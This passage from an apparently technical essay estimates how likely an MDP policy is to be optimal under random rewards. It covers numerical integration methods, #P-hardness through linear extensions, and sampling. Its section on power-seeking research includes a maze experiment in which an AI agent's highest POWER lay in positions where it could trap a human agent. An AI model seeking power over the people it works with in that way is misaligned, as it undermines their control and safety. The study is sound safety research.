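4. Multiply the probabilities. The product is one estimate, and the average over many repetitions is the answer.

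Every repetition gives a positive number, even when the cone is so small that a randomly drawn reward would almost never land in it. Implementations improve the estimate by replacing the random numbers with points that cover the space more evenly, and by reordering the inequalities to reduce the variance. Finding the best order is intractable, so they use a heuristic.

The robot that always stays shows how the method can go wrong. After we flip the signs and rescale, the first inequality is X₁ ≥ 0, which holds with probability 1/2, and the second is X₂ ≥ 6.69 X₁. A repetition that draws X₁ = 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.126, while one that draws X₁ = 1 gives an estimate below one in a hundred billion. The true value, 0.024, is the average over all draws, and nearly all of it comes from a minority with small X₁. With two inequalities this is harmless, because we can take as many draws as we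 like. In a high-dimensional cone, a run may miss the important draws altogether, and its estimates may then agree with one another but all be far too low. According to Botev, the method's main limitation is that the estimated variance can be very small when the true variance is huge.

High dimension alone is not a serious obstacle. The R package mvtnorm, which implements the method, handles up to 1,000 dimensions, according to its manual (Genz, Bretz and colleagues, 2026, *Package ‘mvtnorm’*). Dolgikh and Potanin (2026), in *mnorm*, timed several implementations on a problem in which all correlations are 0.5. mvtnorm had an error of 0.01% after 0.03 seconds in 16 dimensions, and 0.53% after 3.47 seconds in 512 dimensions.

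That test is easy, however. It has the same covariance structure as a single state with 513 actions, so the true probability is 1/513. Typical reward cones with as many inequalities are far smaller. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, which has only 300 inequalities, a policy is optimal with probability about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ on average.

Fampa and Lee tested Genz's method on small solid angles by running it twice, independently, on random cones. The two runs agreed to three significant figures in up to 50 dimensions, but in 100 dimensions they differed by a factor of about ten on a solid angle of order 10⁻⁴². The 30 inequalities of Xu and Rivera's environment are well within the range where the runs agreed, although a few repeated runs would be sensible for a policy with strongly negative correlations, such as always staying.

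The default settings can also give misleading answers. Genz and colleagues set the absolute error tolerance to 0.001 and the relative tolerance to zero. An average policy in Xu and Rivera's environment has a probability of just under one in a million, so an answer of exactly zero would be within the tolerance. Anyone who uses the package for this purpose has to set a relative tolerance and, if necessary, raise the limit on function evaluations above the default of 25,000.

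Botev's own method, minimax tilting, keeps Genz's sequence of draws but shifts the Gaussian from which each variable is drawn. It chooses the shifts that minimise the largest possible single estimate. This guarantees a bound on the relative error, so any large error can be detected. When Dolgikh and Potanin made the 512-dimensional problem harder by requiring every variable to lie below −1 instead of 0, mvtnorm's error grew to 2.84%, while Botev's package had an error of 0.11% and took 11.6 seconds.

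Botev also proves that the relative error vanishes as the thresholds move away from the origin and the probability goes to zero. A reward cone's thresholds are always zero, and its probability is small because the cone is narrow or has many facets, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### State rewards

When rewards depend only on the state, untaken actions have no separate rewards, so the identity matrix disappears from Σ. With 10 states and 4 actions, the 30 advantages vary in at most 9 dimensions, so Σ has no inverse.

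The choice among five coin tosses had this problem on a small scale, because the four reward differences that decide whether the toss between rooms 1 and 2 is optimal are linearly dependent. Here we can find the answer by counting. The toss is optimal when rooms 1 and 2 have the two highest rewards of the four, which has probability 1/6 with independent Gaussian rewards.

Genz's method still works in larger cases because it allows a singular covariance matrix, as *On Multivariate t and Gauss Probabilities in R* specifies. Miwa's algorithm, an alternative in the mvtnorm package, requires a non-singular matrix and handles at most 20 dimensions. To use formulas for simplicial cones, we must first cut the cone into simplicial pieces, then add up their solid angles.

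### The power series

Aomoto and Ribando independently found a series for the solid angle of a simplicial cone in any dimension. If $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are unit vectors along the cone's edges, it is a power series in the dot products $v_i\cdot v_j$ with explicit coefficients. It has one variable for each pair of edges, so a cone with 30 edges has 435 variables.

The series doesn't always converge. Fitisone and Zhou restate the condition in terms of an associated matrix, which has 1 on its diagonal and $-|v_i\cdot v_j|$ everywhere else. The series converges to the solid angle exactly when this matrix is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. Cones whose edges are nearly perpendicular to each other meet the condition easily, but more edges add more negative entries, which makes it harder to meet. In random trials by Fampa and Lee, 57% of cones met it in three dimensions,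 12% in four, 1% in five and none in six.

Fitisone and Zhou get around this by writing any simplicial cone as a combination of cones that all satisfy the condition, some added and some subtracted. They can also choose these cones so that the edges of each can be listed with every edge orthogonal to all but its neighbours, which reduces the number of variables from n(n − 1)/2 to n − 1. But the number of cones can be as high as (n − 1)!, a bound of about 9 × 10³⁰ for 30 inequalities.

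The series can converge slowly. For pieces of this special form, each additional degree multiplies the error by roughly 1 − λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products. In two dimensions no splitting is necessary, and the wedge for always staying has λ = 0.011, so each further correct digit takes about 200 more terms. The narrow cones that are hard for Genz's method are also hard for the series. But the series has only truncation error, not random error, so it is useful for checking other methods in perhaps four or five dimensions.

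### Integrals over fewer variables

The direct integral for an orthant probability in n dimensions has n variables. *Solid-Angle Formulas for Simplicial Cones and Random Shifted Sections of Polytopes* (Schange, 2026) shows that a simplicial cone's solid angle is an integral over only p variables if the cone's edges can be scaled so that their matrix of dot products is the identity plus a matrix of rank p. Every simplicial cone meets this condition with p = n, so the formula reduces the number of variables only when p is less than n.

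State-action reward cones qualify with p at most S. Their covariance matrix is $I+NN^\top$, where N has S columns, so it is the identity plus a matrix of rank at most S. The matrix of dot products is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and it also has this form.

For reward cones we can also derive the shorter integral directly. Fix the rewards of the S actions that the policy takes, which determines all its values. An untaken action a in state s is then harmless if its own reward is at most

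$$t(s,a) = V^\pi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

This happens with probability Φ(t(s, a)), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The untaken rewards are independent of one another, so we can multiply these probabilities and then average over the rewards we fixed:

$$p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{r_\pi}\Big[\prod_{s}\prod_{a\neq\pi(s)}\Phi\big(t(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

In Xu and Rivera's environment, this reduces the integral from 30 variables to 10. The number of variables falls by a factor of A − 1, so it stays the same when there are two actions per state.

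With one state and A actions, the expression becomes the average of $\Phi(y)^{A-1}$ over a standard Gaussian y, which is 1/A. This is a special case of an earlier formula by Kabluchko and Schange (2025). Their paper, *Angles of orthocentric simplices*, gives one-variable integrals for a family of cones in every dimension. They remark that there are still very few explicit formulas this general.

Integrating over one or two variables on a grid is easy and accurate, but with ten variables, even ten points per variable would require ten billion evaluations of the product. The lpRR function in the mvtnorm package, which handles covariance matrices of this form, instead averages the product over a supplied set of Gaussian draws. Each draw requires one evaluation of the policy and, in this environment, 30 values of Φ. As with Genz's method, a few draws may contribute most of the average when the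 cone is narrow.

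## Why exact computation is hard in general

Closed formulas for optimality probabilities cover at most three inequalities. There is probably no efficient exact method for all larger problems, because computing an optimality probability exactly is #P-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no #P-hard problem has an efficient solution.

### Counting solutions

The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems that ask whether a solution exists, where a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. Valiant (1979), in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent*, studied the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. These form the class #P, pronounced "sharp P".

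Counting solutions can be much harder than finding one. Suppose we have n workers, n jobs, and a table of zeros and ones recording who can do which job. Fast algorithms can find a way to give every worker a different suitable job, if there is one. The number of ways to do so is the permanent of the table, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. Valiant proved that computing the permanent is as hard as any problem in #P.

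A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for everything in #P. It is #P-complete if it also belongs to #P. Only "#P-hard" can apply to computing an optimality probability, because the probability is not a count. To prove hardness, one takes a counting problem known to be #P-hard and shows how to solve it in polynomial time using a solver for the new problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for a #P-hard problem would also make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, because the number of solutions determines whether one exists.

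### Polytope volumes

When rewards are uniform on a box, finding an optimality probability means computing the volume of the part of the reward cone inside the box, which is a polytope. *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron* (Dyer and Frieze, 1988) proves that computing the volume of a polytope is as hard as computing a permanent, whether the input lists its facets or its vertices. *Random Walks in a Convex Body and an Improved Volume Algorithm* (Lovász and Simonovits, 1993) credits Khachiyan with also proving that the problem is #P-hard.

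One of Dyer and Frieze's hard cases is remarkably simple: a unit cube cut by a single inequality $w\cdot x\le t$. Lawrence (1989), in *Polytope Volume Computation*, derives an exact formula for the volume that remains when all the weights are positive:

$$\frac{1}{n!\,w_1\cdots w_n}\sum_{v\in\{0,1\}^n}(-1)^{|v|}\max(0,\,t-w\cdot v)^n.$$

Here |v| is the number of ones in v. The sum has one term for each corner of the cube, or about a trillion in 40 dimensions.

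This hard case is not a reward cone, however. Reward inequalities have no constant term, and Xu and Rivera's box, with rewards between −1 and 1, is symmetric about zero. Flipping the sign of every reward reverses the inequality, so a single reward inequality always holds with probability 1/2. Dyer and Frieze's theorem therefore leaves open whether the polytopes that come from MDPs are an easy special case. Showing that they are not would require MDPs whose reward cones are hard to measure.

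### An MDP that counts rankings

The hard counting problem is to count the linear extensions of a partial order. A partial order on n items specifies, for some pairs, which item is below the other. A linear extension is a ranking of all n items that respects every such relation. If the items are courses and the relations are prerequisites, a linear extension is an order in which a student could take all the courses. It is easy to find one by repeatedly picking a remaining course whose prerequisites are already done, but Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that counting all linear extensions is #P-complete.

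We can turn any partial order into an MDP with two types of state:

- For each item, there is an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. We can call these states outcomes.
- For each relation "i below j", there is a decision state with two actions, one leading to outcome i and the other to outcome j.

Let the rewards be state rewards, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and consider the policy that always picks the upper outcome, j.

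Outcome i is worth r(i)/(1 − γ), because the agent collects its reward for ever. The decision state's own reward is the same for both actions, so picking j is optimal exactly when r(j) ≥ r(i). The reward cone of the policy therefore contains the rewards with r(i) ≤ r(j) for every relation in the partial order. Independent draws from one continuous distribution make all n! rankings of the outcomes equally likely. If e(P) is the number of linear extensions of the partial order P, then

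$$p(\pi)=\frac{e(P)}{n!}.$$

Multiplying this probability by n! gives the number of linear extensions. The MDP has one state per item and one per relation, and there are at most n(n − 1)/2 relations, so building it takes polynomial time. Computing optimality probabilities exactly is therefore #P-hard.

Exact computation is hard even when transitions are deterministic and the agent makes at most one choice, whatever the positive discount factor. It is hard for both Gaussian and uniform rewards, since they give the same answer. For rewards between 0 and 1, the part of the cone inside the box is called the order polytope. Chan and Pak's survey *Linear Extensions of Finite Posets* credits Stanley with the formula e(P)/n! for its volume.

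Turner and colleagues require optimality from only one starting state. To handle this case, we can add a start state whose only action leads to a random decision state. A policy that is optimal from that start state must still choose correctly in every decision state, so the probability is the same.

### Four outcomes

Suppose there are four outcomes, with a below c and b below both c and d. The MDP has three decision states, one for each of these pairs, and therefore eight policies. The policy that always picks the upper outcome is optimal when c ranks above a and b, and d ranks above b. Five of the 24 rankings meet these conditions. From worst to best, they are abcd, abdc, bacd, badc and bdac. The policy is therefore optimal with probability 5/24, or about 0.208.

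The other policies can be counted the same way. The last column shows Xu and Rivera's score, which is the probability times the number of policies.

| a or c | b or c | b or d | Rankings out of 24 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | c | d | 5 | 1.67 |
| c | c | b | 3 | 1 |
| c | b | d | 1 | 0.33 |
| c | b | b | 3 | 1 |
| a | c | d | 3 | 1 |
| a | c | b | 1 | 0.33 |
| a | b | d | 3 | 1 |
| a | b | b | 5 | 1.67 |

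The two policies with the lowest score make choices that fix a complete ranking of the outcomes. For example, an agent that picks c over a, b over c and d over b must rank them, from worst to best, as a, c, b, d. Choices that show more about an agent's goal fit fewer possible goals, so the policy's score in this MDP is lower.

Predicting further choices is hard too. Suppose we know the agent's policy is c, c, d and want the probability that its reward favours d over a. Four of the five rankings consistent with this policy place d above a, so the probability is 4/5. Chan and Pak report that computing such probabilities is #P-hard for general partial orders.

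### Two levels are enough

In the example, a and b are always the lower outcome in a pair, and c and d are always the upper one. Partial orders with this property have height two. Brightwell and Winkler suspected that counting linear extensions remains #P-complete for such orders, and Dittmer and Pak (2018) proved it 27 years later in *Counting Linear Extensions of Restricted Posets*. They also proved it for orders built from graphs, in which each edge is above its two endpoints. In the corresponding MDPs, each upper outcome appears in only two decision states.

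Such proofs can't match the solutions of a known hard problem one for one with linear extensions, because the hard problem may have no solutions, while every partial order has at least one linear extension. Dittmer and Pak instead use partial orders designed for particular primes. Each order gives the remainder when the number of solutions is divided by its prime, and with enough primes, the remainders determine that number.

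Arenas, Schild and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Hardness of Counting Orderings*, prove the height-two case without relying on Brightwell and Winkler's theorem. They add q copies of some auxiliary elements and show that the probability that a random ordering satisfies all the constraints is a ratio of two polynomials in q. They reconstruct this ratio from a limited number of counts, then take a limit in which the unwanted effects of the auxiliary elements vanish and only the desired count remains.

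### State-action rewards

With state-action rewards, each action in a decision state has a reward of its own. Let u be the reward for going to i and v the reward for going to j. Going to j is now at least as good when

$$r(j)-r(i)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,(u-v).$$

The agent collects u or v once but the outcome's reward for ever, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The probability should then approach e(P)/n!, and we can bound the difference. For independent standard Gaussian rewards, the inequality above and the simpler r(j) ≥ r(i) disagree with probability arctan((1 − γ)/γ)/π. If the order has m relations, the optimality probability therefore differs from e(P)/n! by at most

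$$\frac{m(1-\gamma)}{\pi\gamma}.$$

Once the probability differs from e(P)/n! by less than 1/(2·n!), multiplying it by n! and rounding to the nearest whole number gives exactly e(P). The discount factor must be extremely close to 1, but the number of digits needed to write it grows only roughly as n log n, so the reduction remains efficient. The same argument works for uniform rewards with a different constant.

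For the four outcomes, γ affects whether rounding gives the correct count, 5. The arcsine formula for three inequalities applies. One pair of advantages has correlation 0, and the other two pairs have correlation 1/(2 + 2ε²), where ε = (1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.5, the probability is 0.165. Multiplying it by 24 gives 3.97, which rounds to 4. At γ = 0.9, the product is 4.97, which rounds to 5.

Because γ must move closer to 1 as the number of outcomes grows, this argument doesn't show that state-action problems are hard at a fixed discount factor such as 0.9.

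The MDPs above also show that computing solid angles exactly is #P-hard, because with Gaussian state rewards, e(P)/n! is the solid angle of a cone. With Gaussian state-action rewards, the cone is simplicial once we remove its free directions, so computing orthant probabilities is #P-hard as well, if we require enough correct digits for the rounding step. Kabluchko and Schange call it generally known that solid angles are difficult to compute, even for simplicial cones, and *Computation of Gaussian orthant probabilities in high dimension* (2014) notes that one exact way of decomposing orthant probabilities takes a factorial amount of computation. Neither remark proves hardness, since a slow method doesn't rule out a fast one.

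### What exact methods can still do

#P-hardness concerns how the cost grows in the worst case. It does not make any particular small problem difficult. Ten outcomes have only 3,628,800 rankings, and a laptop can go through all of them.

If the number of dimensions is fixed, computing the volume of a polytope exactly takes polynomial time. *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* outlines the method of finding the vertices, cutting the polytope into simplices (the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles), and adding up their volumes. Each simplex's volume is a determinant (Baldoni and Berline, 2008, *How to Integrate a Polynomial over a Simplex*), which is easy to compute. But the number of simplices can grow very quickly with the dimension, so the method is realistic for uniform rewards with a handful of components but not for Xu and Rivera's 40 components.

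In high dimensions, the exact volume of a general polytope may be too long to write down. Lawrence constructs a polytope in n dimensions with 2n inequalities whose volume is a fraction with a denominator divisible by every prime between 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹. For n = 20 there are 73,586 such primes, so the denominator has more than a million binary digits. For the MDPs built from partial orders, the answer is always a whole number divided by n!, which is short to write, so they are hard for a different reason.

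Chan and Pak list several classes of partial orders whose linear extensions can be counted in polynomial time, including orders of bounded width, where at most a fixed number of items are mutually unrelated, and orders whose diagrams are trees. For an MDP, we can draw a line between two outcomes whenever some decision state offers a choice between them. If the lines never form a closed loop, we can compute the optimality probability efficiently. This is true of the four-outcome example, whose lines form a single path, a–c–b–d.

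The border between easy and hard classes is narrow. Counting is easy for series-parallel orders, which never contain the four-outcome pattern. N-free orders are a larger class that must avoid the pattern only among immediate relations, meaning those that don't follow from other relations. Chan and Pak describe counting for N-free orders as conjecturally #P-complete, and Arenas and colleagues have since proved that it is, even for orders with three levels.

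For arbitrary orders, some exact methods are much faster than going through all n! rankings. The top outcome in any linear extension must have nothing above it in the partial order, so we can try each such outcome in the top place, count the ways to rank the rest, and add up the counts. In the four-outcome example, the top outcome is c or d. There are three rankings with c on top and two with d on top, for a total of five. If we store the count for each set of remaining outcomes, we need at most 2ⁿ counts.

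Ignoring polynomial factors, *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2^n* (Oka, 2026) reduces the time to about 1.791ⁿ, which is still exponential. The algorithm is faster because it groups items that face the same remaining constraints and records only how many of them are left. For 40 outcomes, which have about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible rankings, this lowers the exponential factor from about 1.1 × 10¹² to 1.3 × 10¹⁰.

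### Approximating without randomness

Although counting linear extensions exactly is hard, randomized algorithms can approximate the count to any chosen relative error in polynomial time. The most recent takes roughly n⁴ steps, according to *Optimal mixing of random-to-random shuffling on linear extensions* (2026). Deterministic algorithms have been much less successful.

Bárány and Füredi (1987), in *Computing the Volume is Difficult*, proved a limit for deterministic algorithms that can learn about a convex body only by asking about points. For each point, the algorithm learns whether it lies in the body and, if not, receives a plane that separates it from the body. Any such algorithm that runs in polynomial time and returns an upper and a lower bound on the volume must, for some bodies in d dimensions, leave a ratio between the bounds of at least

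$$\left(\frac{c\,d}{\log d}\right)^d,$$

where c is a constant.

The proof first runs the algorithm on a ball, where it queries only polynomially many points. It then replaces the ball with either a polytope inside it, whose corners lie on the sphere in the directions of those points, or a polytope around it, whose faces touch the sphere in the same places. Suitably chosen answers to the queries are correct for all three bodies, so the algorithm must return the same bounds for each. But a polytope with so few corners fills only a tiny part of a high-dimensional ball, so the two polytopes have enormously different volumes. The argument fails for a randomized algorithm because we can't know in advance which points it will query.

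A deterministic method that only tested whether a reward lies in the cone, and obtained a violated inequality whenever it doesn't, would work under the same restriction. The theorem still doesn't show that such a method would do badly on reward cones, because the difficult bodies in the proof need not come from MDPs. More importantly, we know the MDP and can write down all S(A − 1) inequalities, so an algorithm need not be limited to testing individual points.

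It is unknown whether an efficient deterministic algorithm can approximate the volume of every polytope given by explicit inequalities. *Deterministically approximating the volume of a Kostka polytope* (2025) calls the problem open and solves it for one special family. *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (Gunluk, 2026) gives an algorithm for a hypercube cut by a fixed number of constraints of a certain form, but the number of inequalities that define a reward set grows with the size of the environment.

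*A Quick Estimate for the Volume of a Polyhedron* (Barvinok and Rudelson, 2022) gives a deterministic estimate for any bounded polytope given explicitly. Suppose the polytope has d dimensions and d + m inequalities. The method finds the polytope's analytic centre, the point at which the product of the slacks in all the inequalities is largest, and then computes two m × m determinants. The guaranteed upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 4.89ᵐ when m is large. The estimate is good when m is small. For a high-dimensional simplex, where m = 1, it is too large by a factor of only about 2.5.

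This method works poorly for reward boxes, because the box alone has twice as many faces as dimensions. In Xu and Rivera's environment, the box contributes 80 inequalities and the cone 30, in 40 dimensions. So m = 80 + 30 − 40 = 70, and the bounds differ by a factor of about 10⁴⁸. We can't use them to determine whether a policy has an average probability of one in a million or is practically never optimal.

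*An Invariance Principle for Polytopes* (Harsha, Klivans and Meka, 2009) constructs a pseudorandom generator for Gaussian rewards, a rule that turns a short string of bits into a point in reward space. Over all possible strings, the fraction of points that lie in the cone is within a chosen absolute error δ of the true probability. The length of the string grows with a power of 1/δ. The method could in principle show whether a policy is optimal for more than a tenth of rewards, but estimating a one-in-a-million probability needs such a small δ that there would be too many strings to enumerate.

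Partial orders allow a more useful guarantee. Each outcome x is given a non-negative number β(x), chosen so that the numbers along any chain (a set of outcomes each below the next) add up to at most 1. Stanley showed that the vectors β form a polytope that also has volume e(P)/n!. For each such β, the polytope contains a box with sides β(x), so the product of the β(x) is a lower bound on the optimality probability. Chan and Pak describe a theorem by Kahn and Kim which implies that, for the β with the largest product, the probability is also at most nⁿ/n! times that product. Finding this β is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve efficiently.

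In the four-outcome example, the best choice is to set every β to 1/2. This gives a lower bound of 1/16 (0.0625) and an upper bound of 0.667, while the true value is 0.208. For 20 outcomes, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 4 × 10⁷. The probability itself can be as small as 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, so we can use even bounds this far apart to detect a randomized estimate that is wrong by many orders of magnitude.

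## Estimating the probability by sampling reward functions

In direct sampling, we draw reward functions from the chosen distribution and count how often the policy is optimal. This works for any distribution a computer can draw from, so it is as easy to use with Xu and Rivera's uniform box as with Gaussian rewards.

We can solve the MDP for each sampled reward function and count how often each policy is optimal. One run then gives an estimate for every policy, so we don't have to choose policies in advance. If we only care about one policy, it takes less computation to run the membership test on each draw and stop at the first positive advantage, which we find after a few checks for most rewards.

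The two counts can differ when policies tie, as they do under state rewards if two actions lead to the same next state. A solver normally returns only one optimal policy, so the tally includes only that one, while the membership test accepts every tied policy.

### How many draws it takes

If h of n independent draws make the policy optimal, the estimate is h/n. It is right on average, and its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is

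$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The robot that always stays has p = 0.024 under Gaussian rewards. With 10,000 draws we should see about 240 hits, and the standard error of the estimate is about 0.0015.

For small probabilities the relative error matters more. Dividing the standard error by p gives roughly 1/√(np), and np is the expected number of hits. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 hits, however rare the hits are. For a target ε, the number of draws is

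$$n=\frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

| What we estimate | Probability | Draws for 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| An action with probability 1/4 | 0.25 | 300 |
| Always staying, two rooms | 0.024 | 4,100 |
| Always staying, ring of three rooms | 0.0015 | 66,000 |
| Average policy, 10 states and 4 actions | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 105 million |
| Average policy, 20 states and 4 actions | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 110 trillion |

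The formula doesn't contain the number of states or the dimension of the reward space. Bigger environments are harder mainly because the same total probability is divided among more policies, but also because each test takes longer.

A program that tests a million rewards per second would finish the ten-state case in under two minutes and the twenty-state case in about three and a half years. Direct sampling can therefore still easily handle Xu and Rivera's case study, at least for policies that aren't far below average. A policy with a score of 0.01 needs a hundred times as many draws as an average one.

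(A standard error of 10% means that the estimate falls within 10% of the truth about two times in three. For 19 times in 20, we need about 384 hits, or 400 million draws for the average policy.)

Since p is unknown, we can't work out n beforehand. One solution is to keep drawing until the hundredth hit. If that takes n draws, 99/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate with a relative error of about 10%, whatever p is.

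Often n draws produce no hits. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. With no hits in 10,000 draws, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.0003. In an environment with 1,048,576 policies, this only means that the score is below about 314. It takes 3.1 million draws without a hit to conclude that a policy scores below average. No number of draws can distinguish a tiny probability from a true zero, such as the probability that always staying is optimal under state rewards.

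We can make each draw more informative by averaging over the untaken actions' rewards, as in the short integral for Gaussian rewards. If rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, an untaken reward stays below its threshold t(s, a) with probability (1 + t)/2, clipped to between 0 and 1, instead of Φ(t). Each draw then contributes the product of these probabilities instead of a 1 or a 0. The variance is never larger than with plain counting, though for narrow cones most of the products will be zero or close to it.

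### Single actions are much easier

In any state, the actions' probabilities of being optimal add up to at least 1, because every reward function makes at least one action optimal. With A actions, at least one has a probability of 1/A or more, so it turns up quickly in sampling. The others may rarely be optimal, but a modest sample still gives good absolute accuracy for every action's probability.

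Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the number of samples needed. For 10 states with 4 actions each, solving about 9,200 MDPs is enough to estimate all 40 action probabilities to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 states with 4 actions each, the number rises only to about 15,000, although each MDP takes longer to solve.

To estimate the probability that one action is optimal, we have to solve the MDP for each sampled reward function, because the rewards that make the action optimal form a union of many cones. We also can't multiply action probabilities to get the probability that a whole policy is optimal. For the two-room robot, staying is optimal with probability 0.36 in A and 0.36 in B. The product is 0.13, more than five times the true probability that staying is optimal in both.

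### What power-seeking research has sampled

The best-known results on power-seeking concern what is optimal for most reward functions, but they are proofs and don't rely on counts of sampled rewards. Turner and colleagues derive theirs from symmetries of the environment, by permuting which states get which rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the method to agents that aren't optimal, provided that permuting the agent's parameters can redirect its choices.

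Turner and Tadepalli work through their examples by hand. In one, an agent choosing its first move in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge takes whichever of five moves has the highest immediate reward. Among the permutations of any reward function, those that favour one of the other four moves outnumber those that favour "down" by at least four to one. The general theorems apply even where computing what the agent does for a single parameter setting would be impractical, and sampling therefore fails. But the theorems bound a ratio between two sets of outcomes and don't estimate how often a particular policy is optimal.

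Experiments in this area have mostly measured something else, which Turner and colleagues call POWER. It is the average value that an optimal agent can get from a state, after removing the reward of the state itself and rescaling:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value under an optimal policy for R. To estimate POWER, we sample reward functions, solve the MDP for each and average the results. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each sample's contribution does too, so 10,000 samples give a standard error of at most 0.005, whatever the size of the environment. Every sample contributes to the average, so the estimate doesn't depend on observing a rare event.

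However, POWER is no substitute for optimality probability, because the action that leads to a state with higher POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In a small environment from Turner and colleagues, moving north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while moving north-east leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. They computed these values directly, without sampling, for uniform rewards and γ = 1.

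Three rooms in a row are enough to produce the same numbers. Suppose the agent can stay in any room or move to the next but can't go back, and that north leads to the first room and north-east to the second. From the first room, a patient agent can settle in the best of the three, and the expected maximum of three uniform rewards is 3/4. From the second, it can choose between two rooms, and the expected maximum is 2/3. But north is optimal only if the first room is the best of the three, because otherwise starting there wastes a step.

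Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, sampled pairs of reward functions to estimate POWER in a maze with 31 open cells and two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. For each pair, they trained the human agent in a fixed environment, froze its policy, and trained the AI agent against the frozen policy. An agent's POWER at a state is the future value it collects from there, averaged over the pairs. The human agent can't adapt to the trained AI agent, so its POWER averages the value it achieves, which may be well below the optimum. They later released their code as POWERplay.

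The two agents' rewards were independent, but their POWERs were negatively correlated across states. States that were good for one agent's prospects tended to be bad for the other's:

| Discount factor | Agents may share a cell (961 states) | Agents may not share a cell (930 states) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

With the higher discount factor and no sharing, the AI agent had its highest POWER in positions from which it could trap the human agent in a dead end.

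Some of the differences behind these patterns are small. For example, when the agents can't share a cell, the human agent's POWER is 0.640 in one state and 0.651 in another. If that difference varied between draws with a standard deviation of 0.2 (a guess), it would take about 5,300 draws to put it four standard errors from zero, which is feasible.

Estimating optimality probabilities for whole policies in the same maze would be hopeless, because even with two choices per state, 961 states allow about 10²⁸⁹ policies. The maze experiments therefore provide evidence about the value of positions, but not about how many rewards make a given policy optimal.

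### Ten thousand rewards in a random MDP

Xu and Rivera tallied optimal policies. They generated MDPs with random transition probabilities, drew 10,000 reward functions, and solved for the optimal policy for each one. The most common policy appeared between one and three times, so they concluded that the distribution of optimal policies was roughly uniform. Random deterministic MDPs gave a similar but slightly weaker result. Sparser rewards didn't make the distribution less uniform.

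If these MDPs had 10 states and 4 actions, like the main case study, the most common policy's count is not very informative. Ten thousand draws can't cover a million policies, so almost every policy gets a count of zero regardless of the distribution. A policy with a score of 800 would have an expected count of only 7.6 and would appear three times or fewer in about one run in eighteen.

The number of repeats is far more informative. Two independent draws produce the same optimal policy with probability

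$$q=\sum_\pi p(\pi)^2.$$

Among n draws there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the share of pairs that match is an unbiased estimate of q. This is the birthday problem, with policies in place of birthdays. The smallest possible value of q is 1/|Π|, where |Π| is the number of policies, and q reaches it only if all policies are equally likely to be optimal. Multiplying q by |Π| gives

$$|\Pi|\,q=\sum_\pi p(\pi)\,G(\pi),$$

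which is the average score of the policies that reward sampling produces. It equals 1 for a uniform distribution and 1.28 for the two-room robot with Gaussian rewards.

Ten thousand draws contain almost 50 million pairs. If all 1,048,576 policies are equally likely, we should expect about 48 matching pairs, give or take 7. If instead half of the policies are never optimal and the other half each have a score of 2, the expected number doubles to 95, so we could easily tell the two cases apart by counting matching pairs. The most common policy would usually appear two or three times in either case, and Xu and Rivera saw no policy more than three times.

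The lower end of the reported range is odd. If the most common policy appears only once, all 10,000 draws gave different policies. With 1,048,576 policies, the chance of that is at most about 2 × 10⁻²¹, because repeats are least likely when all policies are equally probable. Either some of the MDPs were larger than the one in the case study, or the "one" is approximate. An MDP needs nearly 17 million policies, about as many as 12 states with 4 actions allow, to have even a 5% chance of no repeats in 10,000 draws.

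I would also expect a fairly uniform distribution in MDPs like these because every action scatters the agent randomly over all the states. The actions therefore lead to similar average futures, and the choice between them depends mostly on the immediate reward. This is close to the γ = 0 case, where every policy scores exactly 1. I would give this argument more weight than the tally.

A tally also overestimates the probabilities of the policies that appear in it most often. A policy that appears three times in 10,000 draws has an estimated probability of 0.0003 and an estimated score of about 315, but even if all 1,048,576 policies were equally likely, about one run in seven would contain such a policy by chance. To score a policy chosen from a tally, we should run the membership test on fresh draws.

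### Turning the count into a classification problem

Xu and Rivera consider the direct estimate too difficult, because nobody can go through every reward function and a small change in the reward can change the optimal policy. They train a classifier instead.

Flip a fair coin, then take the optimal policy for a random reward on heads (reward sampling) and a random policy on tails (policy sampling). Someone who sees only the policy π has to guess how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads is

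$$c(\pi)=\frac{\tfrac12\,p(\pi)}{\tfrac12\,p(\pi)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{|\Pi|}}=\frac{p(\pi)}{p(\pi)+1/|\Pi|}.$$

Dividing c by 1 − c leaves

$$\frac{c(\pi)}{1-c(\pi)}=p(\pi)\,|\Pi|=G(\pi).$$

So the odds of heads equal the policy's score. A classifier that learns the correct probabilities from many labelled examples gives us the score without counting how often any one policy is optimal.

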